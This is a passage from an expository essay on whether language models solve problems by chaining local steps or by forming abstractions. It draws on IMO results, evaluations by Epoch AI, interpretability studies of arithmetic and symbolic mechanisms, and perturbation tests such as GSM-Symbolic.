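Here n is the length of the input, X[S] is the tokens at the positions in S, P̂_X is the count of each token, and Y is the answer. I is mutual information, which is zero if the tokens and counts carry no information about the answer. The right-hand side means that this information can shrink as inputs get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The task of distinguishing two rings of length m from one ring of length 2m has a globality degree of at least m.

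They conjecture that a transformer that answers directly can efficiently learn to beat chance only on tasks whose globality degree stays constant as the inputs grow. They prove that training fails on a variant with three rings, under some technical assumptions. In their experiments, the training needed grew roughly exponentially with ring size, and a model with 10 million parameters could not learn rings of seven or more within 100,000 steps.

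A less careful test would have missed this. On random graphs with 24 points and 24 links, a transformer got more than 80% right after about 2,000 training steps, but further tests suggested that it was using shortcuts, such as the number of links at each point, instead of following routes.

A scratchpad, which is space to write intermediate results, can remove the difficulty, but only if the model writes the right things in it. Abbe and colleagues extended their proof to show that training still fails when models have a scratchpad but no guidance on what to write. Models trained on written-out routes such as a→x→q→a learned the task easily. To write the next point, a model needs only the current point and the link that leaves it, so the globality degree falls to 3 for rings of any size.

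Even then, a model trained on 6-step routes was perfect on new routes of that length but failed on 12-step ones. The researchers fixed this by making each step depend only on the question and the previous step, so the model could not learn to rely on the route's total length. With the same change, models trained to add numbers of up to 10 digits could add 18-digit numbers. With a less natural input format, models trained on 4-digit numbers could add 26-digit ones.

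These were small models trained from scratch on a single task. A large language model has read many examples of people tracing routes and keeping running totals, and reinforcement learning can reward any working that leads to a correct answer. So the results don't show that today's reasoning models would fail at the cycle task, and we should expect them to follow the links. But for large models too, small steps can answer a global question if the solver knows what to keep track of. In a ring, that is obviously the current position. On the chessboard with missing corners, it is the tally of colours, which most people need a hint to think of.

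### Problem 1 and Problem 6

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known contest for school students, sets six problems, each worth 7 points and requiring a complete proof. In 2025, experimental systems from Google and OpenAI both solved the same five problems, enough for a gold medal. Greg Burnham examined their proofs in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. He concluded that the systems had become more reliable but had shown no new kind of ability. Evan Chen, the US team's coach, rates the difficulty of IMO problems. He rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one 50, a rating only two other problems had received since 2000.

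Problem 1 was the easiest for people. It involves a triangular array with n points along each side, and n lines that together pass through every point. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle. The task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny.

If n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. The triangle's outer edge contains 3(n − 1) points, and a line that doesn't run along a side covers at most two of them, so n such lines would cover at most 2n, which is too few. Removing the line along the side, together with its points, leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, with one line fewer and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this step reduces the problem to n = 3, where a short check shows that the number of sunny lines can be 0, 1 or 3.

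Chen's solution reduces the problem to a smaller triangle in one sentence. Both companies' models took paragraphs of algebra to do the same. Burnham suspects that the models have nothing like human spatial intuition and so could not simply see that removing a side leaves a similar triangle.

But the models did find the reduction, which is the main idea of the problem. They used algebra to justify a step that people accept because they can picture it, and a person would also need several lines to explain that picture to a computer. So Problem 1 is better evidence that models are bad at visualising than that they work without ideas.

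The other solved problems required fewer ideas. Problem 2 was a long geometry calculation. Problem 3 was about functions that satisfy a divisibility condition, and the natural step of trying prime numbers led to the solution. Burnham says that the models took the same approach as people on Problems 3, 4 and 5.

In Problem 6, a person places rectangular tiles on a 2025×2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The task is to find the smallest possible number of tiles. The natural first attempt leaves the diagonal uncovered and fills the rest of each row with strips, which takes 4,048 tiles. A 4×4 grid is large enough to show the start of a much better arrangement. The diagonal method takes 6 tiles on this grid, but we can use 5 if we leave these squares uncovered (row, then column): 1-2, 2-4, 3-1 and 4-3. One 2×2 tile then fits in the middle, and four dominoes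 fit around it like a pinwheel. On the full grid, a larger version of this pattern takes 2,112 tiles.

The solver also has to prove that no arrangement does better. Moving one tile at a time could improve an arrangement without showing that it is the best. One proof considers all the uncovered squares together and uses a theorem that guarantees any such pattern contains a rising or falling sequence of at least a certain length. Burnham says the problem requires creativity and abstraction as well as many steps. As far as he could tell, neither company's system found the right number.

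This fits the local-reasoning view, but people also found Problem 6 extremely hard. According to the programmer Simon Willison, only 6 of the 630 contestants got full marks on it, and only 55 others got any marks. The mathematician Vince Vatter, in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, points out that 46 students had the same total as the models, with nearly full marks on the first five problems and at most one point on the last. Since most of the world's best young mathematicians also failed Problem 6, failing it doesn't show that a solver only chains local steps.

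### Calculation in place of insight

The route that a model takes on problems it can solve may be more revealing. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, which the developer xAI paid for but did not control, found that the model preferred long calculations to conceptual arguments. One example starts with the parabola y = x² − 4 and rotates it by 60° around the origin. The task is to find where the two curves meet in the lower right quarter of the plane. Like other models of the time, Grok 4 worked out the equation of the rotated curve and combined it with the original to get

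3x⁴ + 2√3 x³ − 25x² − 6√3 x + 40 = 0,

which it then solved. There is an easier way. The parabola is its own mirror image, so rotating it has the same effect as reflecting it in a certain line through the origin, y = −√3 x. Any point where the parabola crosses that line stays where it is, and therefore lies on both curves. That leaves only x² + √3 x − 4 = 0.

On harder problems the difference was larger. One problem was to find the probability that a line through two random points in a regular hexagon crosses a pair of opposite sides. The official solution solves a similar problem for triangles, uses that result for rectangles, and then uses these results for the hexagon. Grok 4 described every possible line with coordinates and evaluated a fourfold integral. It was the first model to solve the problem on MathArena, an independent site that tests models on recent contests. Epoch AI notes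 that a contestant probably wouldn't have had time for this method, though it is in some ways more dependable.

Calculation did not help with a 2024 IMO problem about a snail named Turbo, who has to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns with hidden monsters. Each row except the top and bottom has exactly one monster, and no column has more than one. Meeting a monster sends Turbo back to the start, but he remembers where it was. The task is to find the fewest attempts that guarantee he gets across.

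Surprisingly, three are enough. On his first attempt, Turbo walks along the second row until he meets its monster. The rest of that column must be safe, so he only needs to get around the monster and back into the column below it. He can go around on the left or on the right. The next row has only one monster, so it can block at most one of these detours, and he has two attempts left to try both. (If the monster is at the edge of the grid, there is room on only one side, and a staircase-shaped route solves the problem instead.)

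Grok 4 failed the problem all ten times Epoch tested it. It sometimes gave the right number, but with a strategy that doesn't work. The correct solution has only a few steps, each easy to check, so the length of the chain was not the obstacle. The model had to see that finding a monster is useful because it shows that the rest of that column is safe.

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned on similar terms, reached a more mixed conclusion. Deep Think also failed all ten attempts at the snail problem. But on the parabola, it shortened the calculation by using the fact that rotation doesn't change a point's distance from the origin. Epoch had not seen a model do this before. There was a similar contrast on the geometry problem at the 2025 IMO, where OpenAI's solution used only coordinates and Google's mostly used classical facts about circles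 and angles. The two systems got the same score, so language models don't always have to rely on heavy calculation. Epoch suggests that Google may have trained its model on proofs from AlphaGeometry, a specialised system that works with those classical concepts. If so, Deep Think's more conceptual style could be limited to this kind of geometry.

Knowledge can also make up for a lack of new ideas. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of hard problems with short answers, and the people who wrote the problems rated how much background knowledge, precision and creativity each one required. Deep Think did worse on problems that needed more knowledge (a correlation of −0.22) or more precision (−0.24), but creativity made little difference (−0.09). Epoch's explanation is that someone who knows more of the literature has less to invent. The ratings are rough, though, and the model could sometimes avoid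 the intended reasoning. On one practice problem, it worked out small cases, found a formula that fitted them and used it without proof.

An earlier system, Google's AlphaProof, showed in 2024 that small steps can produce a full proof of a hard problem. It solved an IMO problem on which only 1% of contestants got full marks, writing its proof in the computer-checked language Lean. Epoch AI describes the proof as a low-level analysis of case after case, where a person would have used a more conceptual argument. The proof was still correct, so a problem's difficulty for people is a poor guide to whether it can be solved without the ideas they would use.

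### The perfect scores of 2026

In July 2026, the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) announced that its model was the first to get full marks at the IMO (Richard Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). Huawei also announced a perfect score. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the companies received the problems after the students had finished, and the companies had a set time to submit their solutions. Xiaohongshu said that the rules allowed no human help and that the organisers marked its model's proofs. The investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to four other systems, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported 42 out of 42 for each.

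The 2026 IMO was difficult, and only seven of the 666 contestants got full marks. British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) shows that one member of the UK team, which came equal eighth, had a perfect paper, but the other five together scored 1 point out of 35 on Problem 3 and 4 out of 35 on Problem 6. So Burnham's objection about 2025, that the systems had solved only problems of a kind already within reach, does not apply to the 2026 results.

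A perfect score shows that every proof was complete, but it is less informative about method, because a marker gives 7 points for pages of coordinate calculations as readily as for an elegant argument. The companies' statements described the test conditions but not how the models had found their proofs.

Google said in a statement, reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, that its 2025 model explored several possible solutions at once and combined them before answering. Google had also given the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about the IMO. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* explains that models often write many solutions, grade them and submit the best. When MathArena tested public models in 2025, each model wrote 32 solutions and judged them in pairs, in a knockout tournament,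 until one remained. This method had nearly doubled scores in MathArena's earlier work.

By 2026, a model could reach a gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) without expensive search. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-software company Cline, describes a blind-graded test of eight models. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold cutoff, for 12 cents. Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 12 points, so the result doesn't show how much search the hardest problems took.

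### Can search replace an idea?

Every formal proof is a chain of small steps, so in one sense local reasoning is always enough. The difficulty is finding the chain. If there are ten plausible moves at each point, a 20-step proof is one of 10²⁰ possible sequences, which is too many to try. A good idea shortens the proof or shows which moves are worth trying.

Repeated attempts provide a strong argument that search can substitute for having an idea. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting on the right approach, a thousand independent attempts will find it with a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Repetition helps only if the chance isn't zero, and we can't tell from a few failures whether it is zero or just small. Even a model that could solve the snail problem a quarter of the time would fail ten times in a row with a probability of about 6%.

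Repetition only works if the solver can recognise a good attempt. Vatter's example is a problem for first-year students, to show that any n + 1 numbers chosen from 1 to 2n + 1 include two with no common factor other than 1. Neighbouring numbers never share a factor, so GPT-5 Instant grouped them as {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, with 2n + 1 left over. This makes n + 1 groups, so the n + 1 chosen numbers could each fall in a different group. The model either omitted the leftover number or wrongly stated that an odd number never shares a factor with an even one. Starting the pairs at 2 instead, as {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on, would have completed the proof. If 1 is chosen, it has no common factor with any of the others. If it isn't, the n + 1 numbers have to fit into n pairs, so two of them must be neighbours.

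The slower version, GPT-5 Thinking, usually began with the same faulty proof. Vatter could see from the summaries of its working that it found the gap, tried unsuccessfully to repair it, then switched to another approach, which worked. He thinks a mathematician would have sensed how close the original attempt was. The model didn't need that sense, because it could check its work and had time to try again.

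This kind of persistence fails on a large chessboard with missing corners, because no short resolution proof exists unless the solver defines a new quantity, such as the colour tally. Most people would say that a solver who defines that quantity has had the idea, even if the solver found it by trying many possibilities. So part of the disagreement between the local-reasoning and abstraction views is about what to call this step.

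The rest is a factual question about how often models come up with such a quantity when they haven't already learned a suitable one, and whether more computing time makes this more likely. IMO problems are poorly suited to answering it. Bradford (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, mentions a common complaint that contest problems are designed for techniques a keen high school student already knows. Bradford, a high school student, doesn't accept this as a reason to dismiss the results, and the 2026 scores are impressive. But the complaint matters for this question. Contestants get four and a half hours for three problems, so the organisers choose problems with short solutions in familiar terms. A solver good at searching among familiar terms could get full marks without inventing a new one.

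## The view that models form abstractions, and what is found inside them

A contest score can't show whether a model that found the right quantity, such as the colour tally on the chessboard, has a general concept or just searched well. Researchers can look for the concept more directly by tracing how the network computes its answer. These studies give the best evidence for the abstraction view, though the methods they find in models are often messier than textbook methods.

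### How an intervention shows cause

Researchers can record all the activity inside a network as it processes text. Suppose that, while a model adds 36 and 59, they can work out the number 95 from the activity in one layer. This would show only a correlation, because the 95 might be a by-product that no later layer uses.

To test whether activity inside a network causes its answer, researchers have to change the activity and see what happens to the answer. One way is ablation, which means switching off part of the network or fixing its activity at the average value. If accuracy falls, the network needed that part, but we still don't know what the part does.

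Activation patching is more informative than damaging a model, because it can test whether the model gives the particular wrong answer that a theory predicts. Few kinds of damage would produce that answer, though many would make the model wrong. Studdiford and Lupyan used this method when they copied a head's activity from a run on one version of a story into a run on another.

### Adding on a clock

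The most complete explanation of a learned procedure comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions.

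Accuracy on the training questions quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on unseen questions stayed low, so the network had memorised its answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Dziri and colleagues looked for this delayed improvement, called "grokking", in GPT-3's multiplication and did not find it.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles, as we can do on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°. To add 7 and 8 modulo 12, we turn the hand 210° and then another 240°. The total of 450° is one full turn plus 90°, which is 3 o'clock. Adding angles gives the remainder automatically because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started.

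The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, so it combines angles with the standard identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

where w is the angle for one step, here 30°. For 7 and 8, the cosine comes to 0 and the sine to 1, which is the point at 90°. The network then gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

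which is highest when c is correct. In the example, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the clock, the neighbours of the right answer would score more than 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied solves this by adding up the scores from five clocks that turn at different speeds, with w = 2πk/113 for a different whole number k on each clock. We can do the same modulo 12 by adding a second clock that turns 150° per step. The right answer scores 1 on both clocks, for a total of 2. Its neighbours score 0.87 on the first clock and −0.87 on the second, for a total of 0, and no wrong answer gets more than 1.

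The researchers' correlational evidence is that a formula with just these five clocks accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. They also intervened on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network significantly worse, while removing everything else made it slightly better. Of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network, 433 closely followed a formula based on a single clock. When the researchers replaced those neurons' activity with the formula's values, accuracy did not change.

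Knowing the method also let them measure how much the network relied on it at each stage of training. For the first 1,400 passes the network only memorised. From then until pass 9,400 it relied on the clocks more and more, but its performance on unseen questions hardly improved. That performance jumped afterwards, as the network dropped its memorised answers. The training procedure penalised large internal numbers, so keeping both solutions increased the penalty. Without some pressure of this kind, the jump never came. A tester who saw only the scores at pass 9,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorised, when it had already built most of a general method.

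The training data contained only questions and answers, with nothing about angles, so the clock representation was new to the network. Such novelty is nearly impossible to establish for a large language model. But the network formed the representation over thousands of training passes, whereas a mathematician has to form a new concept while working on the problem that needs it. The network also learned to handle new pairs of familiar numbers, not new numbers. GPT-3 could likewise multiply new pairs of numbers of the sizes in its training, so the two results do not conflict.

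Other kinds of network can learn the same method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network trained to do modular addition with pictures also grokked and used periodic features and trigonometric identities. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same task.

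### Arithmetic by many small rules

In a language model's training text, arithmetic is scattered among everything else people write, and what the model learns can be much less tidy. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four models with between 6 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The models had to answer short questions, like "226 − 68 =", immediately and without written working.

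The researchers copied activity from unrelated questions, such as "21 + 17 =", into one component at a time to see which components affected the answer. In Llama 3 8B, the model they describe in most detail, a few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operation together, and neurons in the later layers then produce the answer. When the researchers fixed everything outside this circuit at its average activity, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance. The circuit needed only about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each later layer.

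They then plotted when each of these neurons was active. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of all the numbers in that range. No neuron of this kind can find 226 − 68 alone, but several together can. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 165, and a third those that end in 8. Only 158 is raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and argue that it is neither a general algorithm nor a memorised list of answers.

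The researchers classed 91% of the most important neurons as following at least one such rule. This figure is less firm than the others, because a neuron qualified if the questions that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with the questions the rule covers. They also used only questions the models had answered correctly, so their circuit mainly explains the models' correct answers.

The heuristics don't fit neatly into any of the three views. A rule like "the answer ends in 8" ignores almost everything about the two numbers and applies to a huge number of questions, so it is a small abstraction. People rarely write down rules like "this difference is between 150 and 180", so the models probably inferred many of them from the many sums in their training data. But the models lack a single procedure that works for numbers of any size. A model that depends on a separate rule for each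 range should fail when the numbers go beyond the ranges it has learned, as GPT-3 did.

The transformer design does not prevent a model from learning a clean algorithm. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers and identified the algorithm it used. They then copied this network into a larger one, which they trained on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The larger network reused the addition circuits for both operations.

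### Claude's two routes to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose developer, Anthropic, has not published its size. Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, the researchers trained a more readable substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million "features" that often correspond to one recognisable concept each. They traced which features promoted which others, then tested the resulting explanations by changing activity in the original model.

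Claude adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other uses only the last digits, retrieving the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But when they traced the computation in that conversation, they found the same two routes as before. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. So we shouldn't take a model's description of its own method as evidence for any of the three views.

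The last-digit route uses what is in effect a memorised table of one-digit sums, but its feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in texts with no plus sign. One is a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. Another is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began around 1960, so the model can find the year of publication by adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's answer changed to 1998.

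A wrong answer this specific makes the intervention convincing. The same component does the same job in a sum and in a bibliography, though the two look almost nothing alike. The addition table was certainly in the training data, so the model's achievement was recognising when to use it. Lindsey and colleagues say they do not yet understand how it does this.

Researchers also found a chain of local steps inside Claude. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activates features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. Claude also has a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so even one short answer can combine two of the routes that the three views describe.

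Other features represent relations between words. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same features each time. They then suppressed the features for "opposite" and put in features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model produced a suitable synonym in each language, but the researchers had to make the new features six times as strong as normal.

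Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from these successes. The readable substitute is also an imperfect copy of the model. Their results establish that such mechanisms exist in a working commercial model, but not how often it uses them. The examples are short tasks, whereas a reasoning model writes pages of working for a hard proof.

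### Variables for nonsense words

Addition tables and state capitals are things a model can learn in advance. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a rule that the model has to pick up from the prompt. Here is one of their problems:

iac ilege iac

ptest yi ptest

ks ixe ?

The answer is "ks", because the third item repeats the first. The researchers call this pattern ABA, and some problems used ABB instead. They chose the items at random, so associations between particular words don't help. The task is easy, and psychologists have used patterns like these to test seven-month-old infants. Llama 3.1 70B got 95% right after two examples.

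Yang and colleagues explain this with three kinds of attention heads, which act in order:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the items within each example. In "iac ilege iac", they mark the last item as A because it matches the first. The mark would be the same for any other word in that role.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, work with these marks instead of the words and predict that the next item will be an A.
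- Retrieval heads, in the late layers, look up which word is A in the current line and output "ks".

To test this, the researchers used pairs of examples such as "iac ilege iac" and "ilege iac iac". Both end in the same word, but it plays the role of A in the first example and B in the second. If a head carries information only about the word, copying its activity from one run to the other should change nothing. If it carries the role, the model should switch to the other rule and answer "ixe". They measured the effect as

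s = [f\*(y\*) − f\*(y)] − [f(y\*) − f(y)]

where y is the original answer and y\* is the answer under the other rule. The function f gives the model's score for each answer before the copying, and f\* gives it afterwards. A positive s means that the copying moved the model towards the predicted answer. For the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the words.

A fairly small number of attention heads had clear effects, at the places in the text and roughly the depths in the network that the explanation predicted. Switching off the most important heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while switching off heads at random did so only after nearly all were off.

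The researchers repeated the patching on 12 more models, so the full set ranged from 124 million to 72 billion parameters. The four GPT-2 models, the oldest and smallest, did badly on the task and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. All the others were nearly perfect with ten examples and had all three kinds of head. The same three stages appeared in puzzles about letter sequences and in verbal analogies, though the models used partly different heads for the verbal analogies.

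The roles are not perfectly abstract, because the output of the first two kinds of heads still contains some information about the particular words. But a simple program that learned to tell ABA from ABB using the heads' output on one set of words was more than 98% accurate on completely different words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this mixture of abstract and concrete information could explain why content affects how well models reason.

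The abstract heads that Studdiford and Lupyan found had much less effect on the answers in their study. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, because a model can use plenty of content in stories about everyday events but has only the pattern to use when the words are nonsense.

A model may also have this machinery and not use it fully. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel found the three stages working in three families of models well before the models became accurate. With one example in the prompt, accuracy was 17%, but it rose to 88% when Wessel copied in activity from runs with a different number of examples. With no examples, the same method raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. The one-example result is stronger evidence of underuse, because one example is enough to identify the rule. With no examples, nothing in the prompt indicates which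 rule to follow, and the copied activity can supply that information.

Repeated patterns such as ABA are common in ordinary text, so these models were very likely applying an abstraction they had learned in training. They also had to choose between rules without being told which one to use. The experiment doesn't test whether they could handle an unfamiliar kind of rule.

### When training produces a rule and when it produces a shortcut

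Li and Webb (2026) studied where these mechanisms come from in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained networks of about 90 million parameters from scratch on ABA and ABB problems, which gave them complete control over the training data. Nobody has that control with a finished commercial model.

To measure how far each network relied on abstract roles, the researchers averaged its activity at the third word over many ABA examples, and did the same for ABB. On a new ABA problem, they subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB one, leaving the words unchanged. The "flip rate" is how often the network then gave exactly the answer that the ABB rule requires.

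The flip rate depended heavily on how varied the training data were. One experiment changed how many words were restricted to a single role, either A or B, during training. The flip rate was 98% when no words were restricted and nearly zero when all of them were, because the network could then learn which words belong in which role instead of learning the rule. Both networks were almost perfect on new problems of the kind they had trained on.

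Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words that had seen every word in only one role failed problems that reversed those roles, while networks with much larger vocabularies solved them. Learning more rules also helped. With 100 words, the flip rate was 5% for networks that learned two rules and 95% for those that learned ten. Some networks that started with a shortcut developed abstract roles if training continued long after their answers were right, much as the modular addition network did.

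The design of the network mattered far less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. Even a plain network without attention reached 100%.

So the same network can learn either a shortcut or a rule for the same task, and an ordinary test may not tell them apart. If large models behave similarly, they should have general rules where their training data are varied and shortcuts where the data are narrow. This would fit GPT-4's trouble with uncommon cipher shifts. But these networks are weak evidence about large models. Li and Webb's transformers developed the heads that identify the rule but not the other two kinds, and they applied the rule to new words by a different mechanism.

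### Following the rules of an invented language

Experiments that don't examine a network's internals can also provide evidence of abstraction, if familiar text would lead the model to the wrong answer. In one earlier example, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) found that GPT-4 solved analogies in a shuffled alphabet about as well as people did, once it could run code to count positions (*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*).

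*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) took this further with invented languages. "Stochastic parrot" is a popular term for a system that only reproduces common word combinations. The researchers described the rules of each language in English, gave no examples of correct output, and ran each task 50 times per model. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2 32B, a Llama 3 70B model without instruction training, and Qwen3 32B with and without written reasoning.

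The simplest task used letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw". One version of the prompt listed the pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. The other listed the same pairs as the building blocks of a language and asked for a story in that language. If models just repeat the prompt, both versions should produce similar text. In GPT-4o's stories, the rare pairs typically made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in the first version and 57% in the second. Llama, which had the least training in following instructions, showed no reliable difference.

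Another task asked models to add an irrelevant verb, marked with the ending "-qw", beside each normal one. When the instructions also required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose verbs less similar to the normal ones, although verbs that appear close together in ordinary text usually have related meanings.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented systems with about 15 rules or more. In one task, the first system marks past, present and future with the endings "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz", and the second marks them with "-jx", "-kz" and "-qw", so a model that copies the endings changes every tense. All the models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did. A harder version required answers made mostly of digits and punctuation, which shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with written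 reasoning had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and Llama and OLMo had 0. Qwen sometimes produced the exact answer.

Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one of the strings, in unrelated contexts, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the solutions. But the general ideas of tense, possession and word order appear throughout the training data, and the prompts explained how to use them. This is good evidence that models can apply an abstraction described in the prompt, but it doesn't show that they can form one themselves.

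Comparing the two story prompts works like an intervention on the input. The letter pairs were the same, so the comparison shows that the instruction changed the output, although the prompts also differed a little in other ways. It can't show what representation the model used. Someone who shares Chollet's view could say that the models filled in very flexible templates. The results are much harder to reconcile with the idea that models only track which symbols tend to appear together, which the researchers set out to refute. They don't claim to have demonstrated reasoning. They also found that models did worse as the answers looked less like ordinary text, as McCoy and colleagues would have predicted.

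## Does success depend on resemblance to the training data?

The studies that looked inside networks mostly covered short tasks, and few outsiders can examine the internals of the strongest models. But anyone can run a perturbation test, which changes a problem's wording, numbers or symbols but not its logical structure. A solver that relies only on the structure should do equally well on both versions, so if accuracy falls, the solver was relying on something the change removed.

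The inference fails if the change also made the problem harder, which is easy to do by accident:

| Other reason for a fall | How to check |
|---|---|
| Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder | Keep the numbers the same size, or let the model run code |
| The new version is longer or takes more steps | Compare it with an equally long problem that has the same number of steps |
| The new wording is ambiguous or changes the answer | Ask people to solve the new version from scratch |
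| Unfamiliar symbols are harder to read | Give both versions to people, and test reading separately |
| Chance | Use many problems, and don't count variants of one problem as independent |

Passing a test also has limits as evidence, because no finite list of correct answers can rule out every other rule that fits them. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, all their past sums fit both ordinary addition and "quus", a rule that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The same is true of a student's exam, so in practice we can only test how far from the familiar cases accuracy holds up.

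### New rules and new numbers

An early set of experiments changed a rule that people usually take for granted, such as carrying at ten when adding. In base 9, we carry at nine instead. To add 35 and 27, we add 5 and 7 to get twelve, which is one nine and three, so we write 3 and carry 1. Then 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 63. This is the procedure children learn with one number changed, but people write nearly all their sums in base 10.

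*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared models on ordinary tasks and on "counterfactual" versions with changed conditions, such as arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10. The models did substantially worse on the counterfactual versions, whether or not they worked step by step. A separate check tested whether they understood the new conditions. For base 9, such a check could ask what number comes after 28 (the answer is 30). GPT-4 usually passed, so misunderstanding doesn't explain most of its drop in performance. The models still mostly beat chance on the counterfactual versions, so they had some general ability beyond recalling familiar cases.

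In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made smaller changes to easier problems. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 new sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, got 87% of the original questions right but averaged 79.1% on the new sets. GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. The researchers suggested that models were trying to copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

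GSM-Symbolic's statistics made the drops in score look more certain than they were. The paper tested whether the average of the 50 new scores differed from the original score, and treated the original score as exact. Gemma's 50 scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points, so their average had a standard error of only 0.4, and a gap of one point would have counted as significant. But the original score comes from just 100 questions, with one choice of numbers for each. If we treat it as one more set, Gemma's 87% is 2.6 standard deviations above the average, which would be unusual by chance. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 96% on the original questions and averaged 92.7% on the new sets, a gap of 1.8 standard deviations, which is much less convincing.

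*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* uses the study by Mirzadeh and colleagues to show how such tests should be done. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they don't share those assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the open models, using a method that allows for differences in difficulty between templates. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. One small model, phi-2, still showed a gap between the original and new questions when it wrote its answers in words, but not when it wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic, so its trouble was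 probably arithmetic. The researchers found patterns learned in training to be the best available explanation for only two models.

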